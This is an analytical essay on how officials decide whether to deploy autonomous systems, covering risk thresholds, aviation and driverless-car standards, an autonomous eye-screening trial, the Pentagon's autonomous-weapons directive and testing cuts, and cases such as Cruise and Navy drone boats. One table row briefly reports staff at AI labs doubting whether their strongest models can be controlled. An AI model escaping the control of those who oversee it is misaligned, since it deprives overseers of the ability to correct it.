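The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system accepted some risk of a late recovery so that pilots wouldn't switch it off. Anyone who deploys an autonomous system also accepts some risk, because testing and safeguards never remove all of it. Someone has to judge this residual risk against an acceptance standard, which sets how much risk is tolerable.

Richard and colleagues call the decision to deploy a system the "determination" to field it. The official who makes this decision weighs the test findings alongside operational need, cost and schedule, and so may field a system that the testers doubted or hold back one that they favored.

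Under the US military's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard by the worst harm it could do and how likely that harm is during the equipment's life. A death counts as catastrophic. If a supply truck had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone during its life, the risk would be graded "serious", and the truck's programme manager would need a more senior official to accept it. At 1 in 100, the risk would be graded "high", and the decision would go to the head of acquisition for the whole service.

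Engineers rarely have such a probability for software. The standard therefore classifies software by how much control it has over the hazard, with "autonomous" as the top category, and calls for more analysis and testing as that control increases. An official who accepts the truck's risk would know how thoroughly engineers had checked the camera software, but not how often it fails to detect a person.

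### A threshold for deploying

Suppose the truck is either good or bad, nobody knows which, and the army can deploy it or keep its human drivers. Compared with waiting, a good truck brings a benefit B and a bad one costs C. If p is the probability that the truck is good, deploying is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and waiting is worth zero. Deploying is better when

p > C / (B + C)

In peacetime a good truck mostly saves wages, so B might be 10, while a bad one might kill people on the base, so C might be 90. The army should then deploy only if it is more than 90 per cent confident that the truck is good. In a war where the enemy ambushes supply convoys, a good truck saves drivers' lives. If that raises B to 90 and C stays the same, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. An army that is 70 per cent confident should therefore hold the truck back in peacetime but, on the same evidence, deploy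 it in the war.

The army can therefore field a system with less testing in wartime and still have the justified confidence that deployment requires. It needs less confidence than in peacetime, but still needs good grounds for it.

US officials make this kind of case for weapons that shoot down drones. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A month later, Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, described a memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons. The urgency is a good reason to think B is high, but it isn't evidence about p. If a weapon misses the drones, the troops gain nothing from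 having it early, however badly they need protection. Officials who want a system quickly also have a reason to overestimate B.

The formula compares deploying now with never deploying, so it leaves out the option of testing first. With the wartime values and a 60 per cent chance that the truck is good, deploying at once is worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 90 = 18. With a perfect test, the army would deploy only a good truck, which is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 minus the benefit lost to the delay. Skipping the test would be better only if testing used up more than two-thirds of the time in which the truck was needed. A more realistic test that let through half of all bad trucks would still be worth doing if it took less than a third of that time. An army can therefore do better by testing first even when the chance that the truck is good is well above the threshold.

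The formula also omits irreversible harm. The army can withdraw a truck that keeps getting stuck, but it can't undo a death, or a war that began when an autonomous weapon shot at the wrong aircraft. That is a reason to want more confidence than the formula requires, but not a decisive one, because the deaths of drivers ambushed while deployment is delayed are also irreversible.

The formula also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. Soldiers gain most from a truck that works well, but villagers along the road bear much of the risk if it fails, and nobody asked for their consent. A regulator concerned about this could cap the risk to bystanders regardless of the benefit to the army.

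### Standards for aircraft and cars

Regulators usually set a standard in advance rather than calculate a threshold like this for each system. The table compares four civil regimes with the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

| Regime | Acceptance standard | Who decides before use | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large passenger aircraft, US and Europe | Each kind of catastrophic failure less than once per billion flight hours | Aviation regulator certifies the design | In force; the US regulator updated its rule in 2024 |
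| Driverless cars, UK | At least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers | Government authorises the vehicle | Act passed in 2024; full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Cars, US | Federal equipment standards, with no test of driving skill | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles; California also requires permits | In force; under a 2024 law, California police can cite companies for driverless cars' traffic violations from July 2026 |
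| Automated driving, UN rules | No collision that a competent and careful driver would have foreseen and prevented | National authority approves the vehicle type | Lane-keeping rule in force since 2021; wider draft went forward in January for a vote planned for June |
| Autonomous weapons, US | "Sufficient confidence", with no number | Three senior Pentagon officials | President Trump ordered a rewrite in June |

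Regulators derived the aviation figure from the accident record. There was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. To do no worse, a new design could have one such system-caused accident per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, so each could occur once per billion hours.

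For hardware, engineers demonstrate this through redundancy rather than by flying for billions of hours. If each of two independent control channels fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. For software, regulators accept a demanding development process instead of a measured failure rate. The standard therefore depends on the engineers' assumptions. Boeing's analysis of the 737 Max assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract a false activation of its automatic nose-down system. After false activations on two flights, the pilots couldn't regain control and 346 people died.

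The UK standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average, like Waymo's benchmark, includes drunk and distracted people. In the US, about 30 per cent of road deaths involve a drunk driver. If drunk drivers account for only a small share of miles driven, a car would have to beat the average death rate by roughly 30 per cent to match sober drivers. But nobody has a crash rate for sober drivers or for careful and competent ones. The Automated Vehicles Act also aims for roads in Great Britain to be safer with the authorised vehicles than without them, which an assessor could measure more easily.

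The UN's lane-keeping regulation makes a similar standard testable by describing the driver mathematically. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes a little over a second to notice the danger and begin braking, and then brakes hard. The automated car must avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided. Waymo's test against a model of an attentive driver uses the same idea. This approach works for a cut-in on a motorway, but nobody has written an equation for how a careful driver responds to a road worker's ambiguous wave. If the UN's members adopted the wider draft on schedule, it would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest.

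In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for features such as brakes and lights. A car's driving software doesn't need federal approval before the car goes on the road, though the regulator can order a recall afterwards. The company therefore makes most of the decision unless a state intervenes. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and a second agency decides whether the company may charge passengers. Texas required no permit when Aurora launched its driverless trucks there in April 2025, but passed a law later that year requiring authorisation.

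### When one trial was enough

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist without a doctor having to interpret the picture.

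The main evidence was a single trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. For 819 participants, they could compare the software's result with the grading of more detailed images by experts at an independent centre.

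Of these 819 people, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them (87.4 per cent). It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others (89.5 per cent). The researchers had recruited extra patients at high risk, and after correcting for this they reported 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, above the goals of 85 and 82.5 per cent they had set in advance. The software couldn't produce a result for about 4 per cent of the patients whose reference images were good enough to grade.

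The software missed 25 people with the disease, and about a quarter of the people it would have referred didn't need a referral. Those error rates would be unacceptable in an aircraft, but here a person with a false alarm sees a specialist, who finds nothing wrong. The disease usually develops over years, so a patient whom the software misses has a good chance of being caught at the next yearly check. Many people with diabetes skip the specialist examination, so an imperfect test in the family doctor's office can find disease that would otherwise go unnoticed. C is therefore small compared with B in the threshold formula.

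The modest target also made the trial feasible. With 198 cases of the disease, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate ran from about 82 to 91 per cent. The true rate could therefore be a little below the 85 per cent goal, but the interval rules out a very poor test. Showing a miss rate below one in a million would have taken about 3 million cases without a miss.

The trial also avoided most of the difficulties of testing a driverless truck. The software has one task and gives a yes-or-no answer. The reading centre provided a test oracle. Ordinary clinic staff with a few hours' training took the photographs, as they would in practice. The developers froze the software before the trial, and nobody was trying to deceive it.

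Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, which is a reason for caution, although the independent reading centre and the goals set in advance limited the scope for bias. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee a benefit to patients, as Tate's example of cancer-reading software showed. Wolf and colleagues (2024) later tested part of the benefit in a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the autonomous examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, but only 22 per cent of the comparison group completed an eye examination. This is strong evidence that offering the autonomous examination gets more people checked, which is the main way such a system could save sight.

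### Cars only slightly safer than people

Driverless cars present a harder choice, because during each year of delay people die in crashes that a better driver would have avoided. In *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated the harm from delay by comparing allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran the comparison for many possible futures because nobody knew how quickly people would adopt the cars or the software would improve.

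The early launch saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some cases the difference was more than half a million lives. Much of the difference arises because a small reduction in risk adds up over billions of miles. The model also assumes that cars improve as they gain experience on the road, so a late start can delay those improvements.

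The result is persuasive if somebody knows that the cars are 10 per cent safer, but nobody knows this before launch. Kalra and Paddock's earlier calculation implies that demonstrating a 10 per cent reduction in deaths would take about 50 billion miles of driving. A regulator who tried to apply the 10 per cent rule would therefore be approving cars that might be somewhat safer or somewhat more dangerous than human drivers. The case for an early launch also weakens if engineers can improve the software nearly as fast through simulation and small pilots.

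A public backlash could reverse the result as well. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars take over a fifth of the driving. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 800 lives a year, and cars that are 80 per cent safer would save 6,400. If anger over early crashes delayed the better cars by a year, the delay would cancel out the lives saved in eight years by the early launch.

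People seem to want self-driving cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed people in China and concluded that the cars would have to be four to five times as safe for the public to tolerate them. But so far the backlash after serious crashes has fallen mainly on the company involved. After one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber stopped testing on public roads for months and later sold its self-driving business, while Waymo carried on and expanded. This is some evidence that one company's serious crash would not make the whole industry collapse, though it could still set back competitors.

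A lower overall death rate can also come with more deaths in one group of road users. If human drivers killed 800 vehicle occupants and 200 pedestrians, a driverless fleet that killed 650 occupants and 250 pedestrians over the same distance would be 10 per cent safer overall but 25 per cent more dangerous for pedestrians, many of whom would never use the service. RAND's comparison counts total deaths, so it would favour launching the fleet. A regulator could avoid this by requiring that no major group of road users be worse off, but everyone else would then have to wait longer.

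### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires tests and training that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must also keep to the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This explicitly does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

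Testing must be proportionate to the consequences of an unintended attack. Officials therefore have to weigh B against C, but the directive does not specify values for either. This lets one rule cover both a small defensive gun and a long-range missile, but two panels could also reach opposite decisions from the same test results and both say they had followed the rule.

Besides assessing the weapon's performance before fielding, the officials check that operators can understand the controls and exercise judgement, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that somebody will watch for changes in how and where units use it. To allow for faults that appear only in service, the directive also requires prior tests showing that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

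Many systems don't need the senior review. A supervised autonomous weapon that defends a staffed base against sudden attacks is exempt if its targets are equipment. Patriot's automatic mode appears to qualify when used to protect a base from missiles, despite the shoot-downs of 2003. Exempt weapons still require testing. The directive doesn't cover unarmed systems such as the supply truck, but the Department of Defense advises its testers to apply the same principles to them.

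Whether a weapon needs review also depends on how the military intends to use it. A weapon is semi-autonomous, and exempt, if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds, ranks and recommends those targets. An officer who had 12 seconds to approve each recommendation would count as selecting the target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that some weapons that could operate fully autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts them to that mode. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

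It isn't publicly known whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) recalled that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review. After the 2023 update, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Withholding this information may protect military secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the review is demanding or has simply not been used.

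The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to this exception. The waiver covers the senior approvals but not the directive's separate requirement for testing. In terms of the threshold, urgency justifies accepting a lower p, but a waiver also removes the check by senior officials on whether the system meets even the lower threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists requirements to notify Congress of any waiver and to report yearly, until 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the military has approved and deployed.

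The rules may already have changed, because a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. One aim was to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. In a letter a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could compress testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might deliberately provoke such an incident to get an ally to close its bases to US forces. Such a closure would make C larger than the immediate damage, and a test of the weapon alone wouldn't reveal this.

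A Senate committee moved in the other direction that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review into law, add testing criteria, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters evidently think faster adoption is compatible with a legally binding review. Price (2026) reports in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

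### Staged and temporary approval

An official can deploy a system in stages. For example, the army could send out ten trucks on one route, look at the results, and then add trucks and routes. This limits the damage if the trucks are bad and produces evidence that no test track can.

A stage works as a test only if a bad system would probably fail it. Suppose one serious failure in 1,000 trips is unacceptable. A truck that fails at that rate has a 90 per cent chance of completing a stage of 100 trips without a failure, so a clean result would hardly change anyone's opinion. Under the rule of three, the test would need about 3,000 clean trips. A short first stage may still be a sensible way to limit harm, but the official shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that the army can safely send out 1,000 trucks.

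The next stage also has to resemble the last one. Success between two depots is good evidence for adding trucks on the same road, but weak evidence for a route through a town. Before seeing the results, the official should decide which ones would stop the expansion, since almost any single failure can look like bad luck to people who have already planned the next stage.

California's treatment of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows both the value and the limits of deploying in stages. In August 2023 one state agency allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the city's fire officials. About a week later, after a collision with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet. In October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped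 and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

The permits were a real constraint, because the state withdrew them. But the earlier stages had not revealed the dangerous manoeuvre, and the regulators relied on Cruise to tell them what had happened. The department accused Cruise of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. Staged approval can't work if the company controls the evidence and conceals its failures.

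A time limit forces officials to review their decision even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. In 2020 the US road-safety regulator gave Nuro, which makes small driverless delivery vehicles, a two-year exemption for up to 5,000 vehicles, on condition that it report on their performance. The exemption was from rules requiring equipment such as mirrors, which an unoccupied vehicle doesn't need, and didn't certify that the software could drive.

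Richard and colleagues want approvals of AI agents to have expiry conditions, which would make the decision to field one "a continuing act". The approval of a naval agent might lapse after a month of accumulated memory, or as soon as another agent joined the network. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved. Much then depends on who decides which changes are substantial. The directive's expert working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service or agency responsible for the weapon asks.

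Renewal also tends to be easier than the original approval, whatever the evidence. Once the army has moved its drivers to other jobs, withdrawing the trucks would stop deliveries. The benefit of keeping them might then be 90 even in peacetime, and an official who needed 90 per cent confidence to launch the trucks would need only 50 per cent to renew them. The army could prevent this by keeping enough drivers in reserve to do without the trucks, but would then lose much of the saving that made the trucks attractive.

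## Is lack of trustworthiness the main obstacle?

A driverless truck can go undeployed because tests showed that it hits people, because nobody has shown that it doesn't, because the tests are taking too long, or because the army has no money to buy it. The argument's conclusion is about missing evidence, so supporting it requires cases in which a system might well be good enough but officials hold it back for lack of proof.

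People who want faster deployment disagree about how to achieve it. Government auditors recommend better testing, the Pentagon's current leaders want to remove testing requirements, and some former officials mostly blame budgets and organisation.

### How much delay testing causes

The most detailed measurements cover American weapons in general, most of them not autonomous. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the armed services' own tests and reports to Congress. For its *FY 2014 Annual Report*, the office studied 115 programmes delayed by six months or more. The delays lasted up to 15 years, and most had more than one cause.

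| Cause of delay | Programmes affected | p-value for a link with the length of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that testing found in the system | 87 (76%) | 0.11 for operational testing, above 0.30 for developmental testing |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 (63%) | 0.08 |
| Manufacturing, software development, integration or quality control | 61 (53%) | 0.001 |
| Severe cost overrun | 34 (30%) | 0.08 |
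| Problems in running the tests | 26 (23%) | above 0.30 |

Problems in running the tests, such as trouble with instruments or test equipment, were the least common cause of delay and never the only one. J. Michael Gilmore, who directed the office at the time, concluded that fixing faults, rather than testing, delays programmes. An earlier review of 40 delayed programmes found that faults discovered in testing had caused delays in 37 of them. According to *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011), the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Ashton Carter, co-signed that review, so the finding didn't come only from testers, who had their own work to defend.

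The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if the cause had no effect on the length of the delay. By this measure, the evidence is strongest for manufacturing and software problems and fairly weak for faults found in testing. The study therefore shows that testing very often finds faults, but not that those faults explain the longest delays.

The study also leaves out the time already planned for testing, which matters to critics of testing. The researchers measured delay against each programme's schedule. If planners allow two years for tests and the tests take two years, the study records no delay, although the weapon might have entered service two years earlier without them.

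Disputes over how much testing to do seem to cause little delay on most programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined such disputes in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). The armed services reported significant disputes with the test office on 42 of the 454 programmes that the office oversaw between 2010 and 2014. GAO studied ten of the 42 and found that the test office had valid concerns in every case. Only three of the disputes had, or could have had, a considerable effect on cost or schedule, although two of those involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Some service officials still thought the office had asked for more testing than they needed.

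A single programme can have both kinds of delay. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports GAO's finding that 13 destroyers of one type are 55 months behind schedule because of hiring difficulties, supply problems and design changes. The Navy will also declare the type ready for initial operations about three years late because of changes to the operational test plans.

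The causes of delay are harder to separate for uncrewed aircraft. Air Force Times reports that the MQ-25, a drone that will fly from aircraft carriers, is two and a half years late for its first operational use and 26 months late in finishing operational testing. Testing may not have caused the delay, because a late aircraft also makes its tests late.

### The case for better testing

The Army's Spider, a networked landmine system, shows how poor testing can delay a weapon. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft collection of case histories, explains that developmental testers focused on technical requirements rather than on whether soldiers could operate the system, and that soldiers couldn't operate it in operational tests. The Army needed six rounds of these tests, along with better software and training, before Spider passed in 2012. Full production was delayed by seven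 years. If testers had given an early version to a few ordinary soldiers, the designers could have simplified the software before the design was settled.

Operational testing found faults in 49 of the 115 delayed programmes, and in 17 of those, developmental testing had found none. Faults found this late take longer to correct, so finding them earlier could save a lot of time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practice of leading companies, which test repeatedly as they develop a product and still get complex systems to market quickly. GAO made 13 recommendations for speeding up weapons programmes in this way. The Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress that Senator Warren's office (2026) published.

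Autonomous systems should benefit even more, because their testers often lack a usable method. A company with an excellent driverless car might need hundreds of millions of miles to prove its quality through road testing alone. A convincing way to count simulated miles or design evidence toward that proof could bring the launch forward by years.

Evidence may also matter when no official demands it. Aurora completed its safety case before launching driverless trucks in Texas, although the state required no permit. This fits the argument's first premise, that those responsible deploy a system only if they have justified confidence in it, but fear of lawsuits could also explain Aurora's caution.

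The delay figures show that lack of trustworthiness is a common obstacle, but they provide little evidence about the lack of *demonstrated* trustworthiness that the conclusion describes. In those 87 programmes, testers found faults that needed fixing. Better testing would have helped by finding the faults sooner, not by reassuring officials about weapons that already worked.

### The case against testing requirements

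AI models improve so quickly that a model may be out of date by the time a slow approval process ends. If approval takes six months and a developer releases a new model every two months, the military will always receive a model that is three releases old. Even excellent tests of that model would provide no direct evidence about the newest one.

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made speed the priority in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models.

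The strategy requires officials to eliminate "blockers" and lists data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing among the obstacles, although the sentence is loosely written and Hegseth could have meant obstacles *to* testing. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law and refer other blockers to senior officials for an immediate decision.

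Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Even three days can matter in a war, and an army that waits for near-certainty about every tool may lose to one that doesn't. Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that barriers in areas including testing would now count as "operational risks", as Lopez reported for the Pentagon in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

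Hegseth applies a single comparison of risks to every system. But whether speed is worth the risk depends on the decision threshold, which differs between a program that drafts contracts and one that recommends targets. The strategy contains no estimate of either risk or of how much time testing takes.

It does offer another way to learn about a system, "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try the software, developers hear about problems within days, and a new version follows. This can produce good evidence when mistakes are frequent, visible and minor, as when an assistant misquotes a regulation to a clerk who knows it. The method works badly for a planning agent whose mistake looks plausible and is discovered only after a unit has moved.

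A 30-day limit doesn't rule out serious testing either. A team with automatic checks could run a new model through thousands of saved cases in a weekend. A realistic exercise with tired staff officers takes much longer to arrange, but testers would learn from it whether the officers notice the model's errors.

The board can't waive everything, because US law requires the test director to judge whether operational testing was adequate before a major weapon goes into full production. But many AI tools and prototypes fall outside such rules, so board members have to decide which checks are redundant and which would catch a dangerous fault. Those decisions take expertise in testing, and the Pentagon had recently lost a good deal of it.

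### Cutting the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*. He said the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the change would get weapons to the forces faster and save $300 million a year. The complaint was not new; GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) dealt with an earlier Pentagon proposal to change the same office's practices to save time and money.

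A former senior official told Defense One that the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the armed services run the tests themselves and the office adds a second opinion. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards. Seven months later, Hegseth gave the new board the power to waive requirements.

Other former officials were more alarmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) quotes Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, who counted contractors as well and expected the remaining staff to fail at their mission. "No testers, no failures," he said, suggesting the aim was to rush new programmes through. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, said an independent office was needed to "keep people honest", since a programme's managers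 might not admit they had tested badly. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, valued the office but called it burdensome and thought reducing its scope might make sense.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) mostly supported the critics. It found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The end of one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

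The office's original size is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's count as 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, rather than the 94 staff reported in 2025. The office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, according to GAO, but its land warfare group had only 5, down from 19 before the cut. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes were cancelled or merged.

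None of this shows whether weapons reached the forces any sooner. In their letter, the lawmakers complain that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cut, and that by the end of July it had removed the office's annual reports from the office's website. If the remaining tests find fewer faults, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the weapons are better or fewer people are looking for faults.

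The Pentagon's fast-track programmes suggest that most of the delay comes from something other than the test office's oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes, and its staff feared that the armed services were choosing this route to avoid testing requirements. If oversight were the main cause of delay, these programmes should move quickly, but Defense Daily's *DoD Backing of ‘Innovation’ and Fast Fielding Yet to Pay Dividends* quotes GAO's judgement that the Pentagon "remains alarmingly slow" despite these routes. The evidence isn't decisive, because the services do their own testing on fast-track programmes.

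### Money, contracts and organisation

Radha Plumb, former head of the Pentagon's AI office, and Michael Horowitz, a former defence official who worked on new technology, think the Pentagon's difficulty is getting AI from successful trials to wide use. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), they argue that it keeps treating AI as a research project, even in areas with proven results, and that its slow administrative and budget process has restricted adoption. They call the supposed choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy".

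Their main example is a programme that gives military headquarters AI tools for combining and acting on large amounts of data. Its developers worked directly with the people who would use it and changed the headquarters' procedures along with the software. They had a basic working version in eighteen months and deployed it around the world six months later. If the programme got through the Pentagon's ordinary safeguards that quickly, those safeguards can't be what stops every other programme. But Plumb's old office led the programme, and they object in the article to that office's demotion, so their account isn't neutral.

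The delay study is better evidence. Funding, scheduling and management problems affected 72 of the 115 programmes, and manufacturing and software problems had the clearest link with long delays. Hegseth's list of blockers also supports this explanation, because it includes data, contracts and hiring. In the SpaceX speech he complained that much of the Pentagon's data was "stranded" in separate databases. Even an AI system that did well in tests can't plan supplies if it can't read the supply records.

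Contract terms can also keep a system out of use. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had reduced its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused its demands on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The January strategy had already called for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI. Better test results for Claude wouldn't have resolved the dispute, because it was about what the military could do with the models.

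Some of these obstacles are hard to separate from trust. A budget office is more willing to pay for a drone that it believes will work. A company that must compensate people injured by its trucks needs to estimate how many injuries there will be, and so does its insurer. But money and law can also change a decision without any new evidence about the system. For example, the trucks might go into service if a government took over the company's liability.

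### Four cases

The cases below can show whether the argument's premises hold when someone has to make a decision. They can't be used to estimate how common each obstacle is, because they come from different fields and were chosen because they made news.

| Case | What happened | Stated reason | Did evidence of trustworthiness decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's driverless taxis, 2023 | California suspended permits for taxis already in service | Unsafe performance and misrepresented safety information | Largely, but only after deployment |
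| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | The Pentagon paused a software contract, and the unit buying the boats came under review | None given publicly; insiders described failed tests and doubts about cost | Partly |
| Ukrainian drones with autonomous guidance, 2024–26 | Ukraine sent them into combat by the thousand | Russian jamming and a shortage of soldiers | Partly, and mostly through results in combat |
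| The strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI delayed a release; staff at both companies questioned further ones | Cyber risks and doubts about control | Largely for public release, much less for use inside the companies |

*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) gives four legal grounds for the suspension. The DMV had decided that the cars weren't safe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, that the company's conduct made its road tests an unreasonable risk, and that public safety required an immediate suspension. The DMV withdrew the part of its approval that depended most on confidence in the software, but still let Cruise test cars with a safety driver on board.

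This supports the first premise as a rule that a regulator will enforce, but the regulator applied it only after a pedestrian was injured. The case also weakens the second premise, that confidence must come mainly from testing. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reported that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. More test miles wouldn't have helped a regulator who couldn't believe the company's account of them. Waymo continued to carry passengers in the same city, so the suspension reflected distrust of one company and its cars rather than a general inability to prove that driverless taxis are safe.

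In a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and another ran into it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans, who reported the accident for Reuters that August, also described an earlier test in which a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

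The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. Testing seems to have worked as intended in this case. It showed that the boats weren't yet fit for use, so better evidence wouldn't have made them ready to deploy.

The programme had other problems. The Navy had dismissed the admiral in charge after investigators upheld a complaint, and the deputy defence secretary had questioned whether some of the boats were worth their cost. Ukraine's mostly remote-controlled drone boats cost about $250,000 each, while the American ones could cost as much as a few million dollars. Even if the software had passed every test, officials might still have preferred cheaper boats like Ukraine's.

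Meanwhile, the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, whose boats were in both accidents, and the company was building dozens a month. The Navy was buying the hulls before anyone had shown that the autonomy worked. The first premise therefore doesn't describe how officials buy equipment, though it may still describe how they send it into combat.

**Ukrainian drones.** Trench Art describes how Russian jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, led Ukraine to adopt AI guidance for the last part of an attack. The unreliable link, which would be an obstacle for a remotely controlled system, was a reason to deploy autonomy. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) explains that some drones also navigate without satellite positioning, by matching roads and rivers on camera to stored satellite images, and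 then switch to autonomous control for the final approach.

Autonomous navigation seems to make drone strikes much more successful. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that it raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. CSIS based its study on interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, and didn't present the figures as the results of a controlled trial. The drones also aren't fully autonomous, since people still decide whether to attack. CSIS thinks Ukraine hasn't gone further mainly because the technology isn't good enough.

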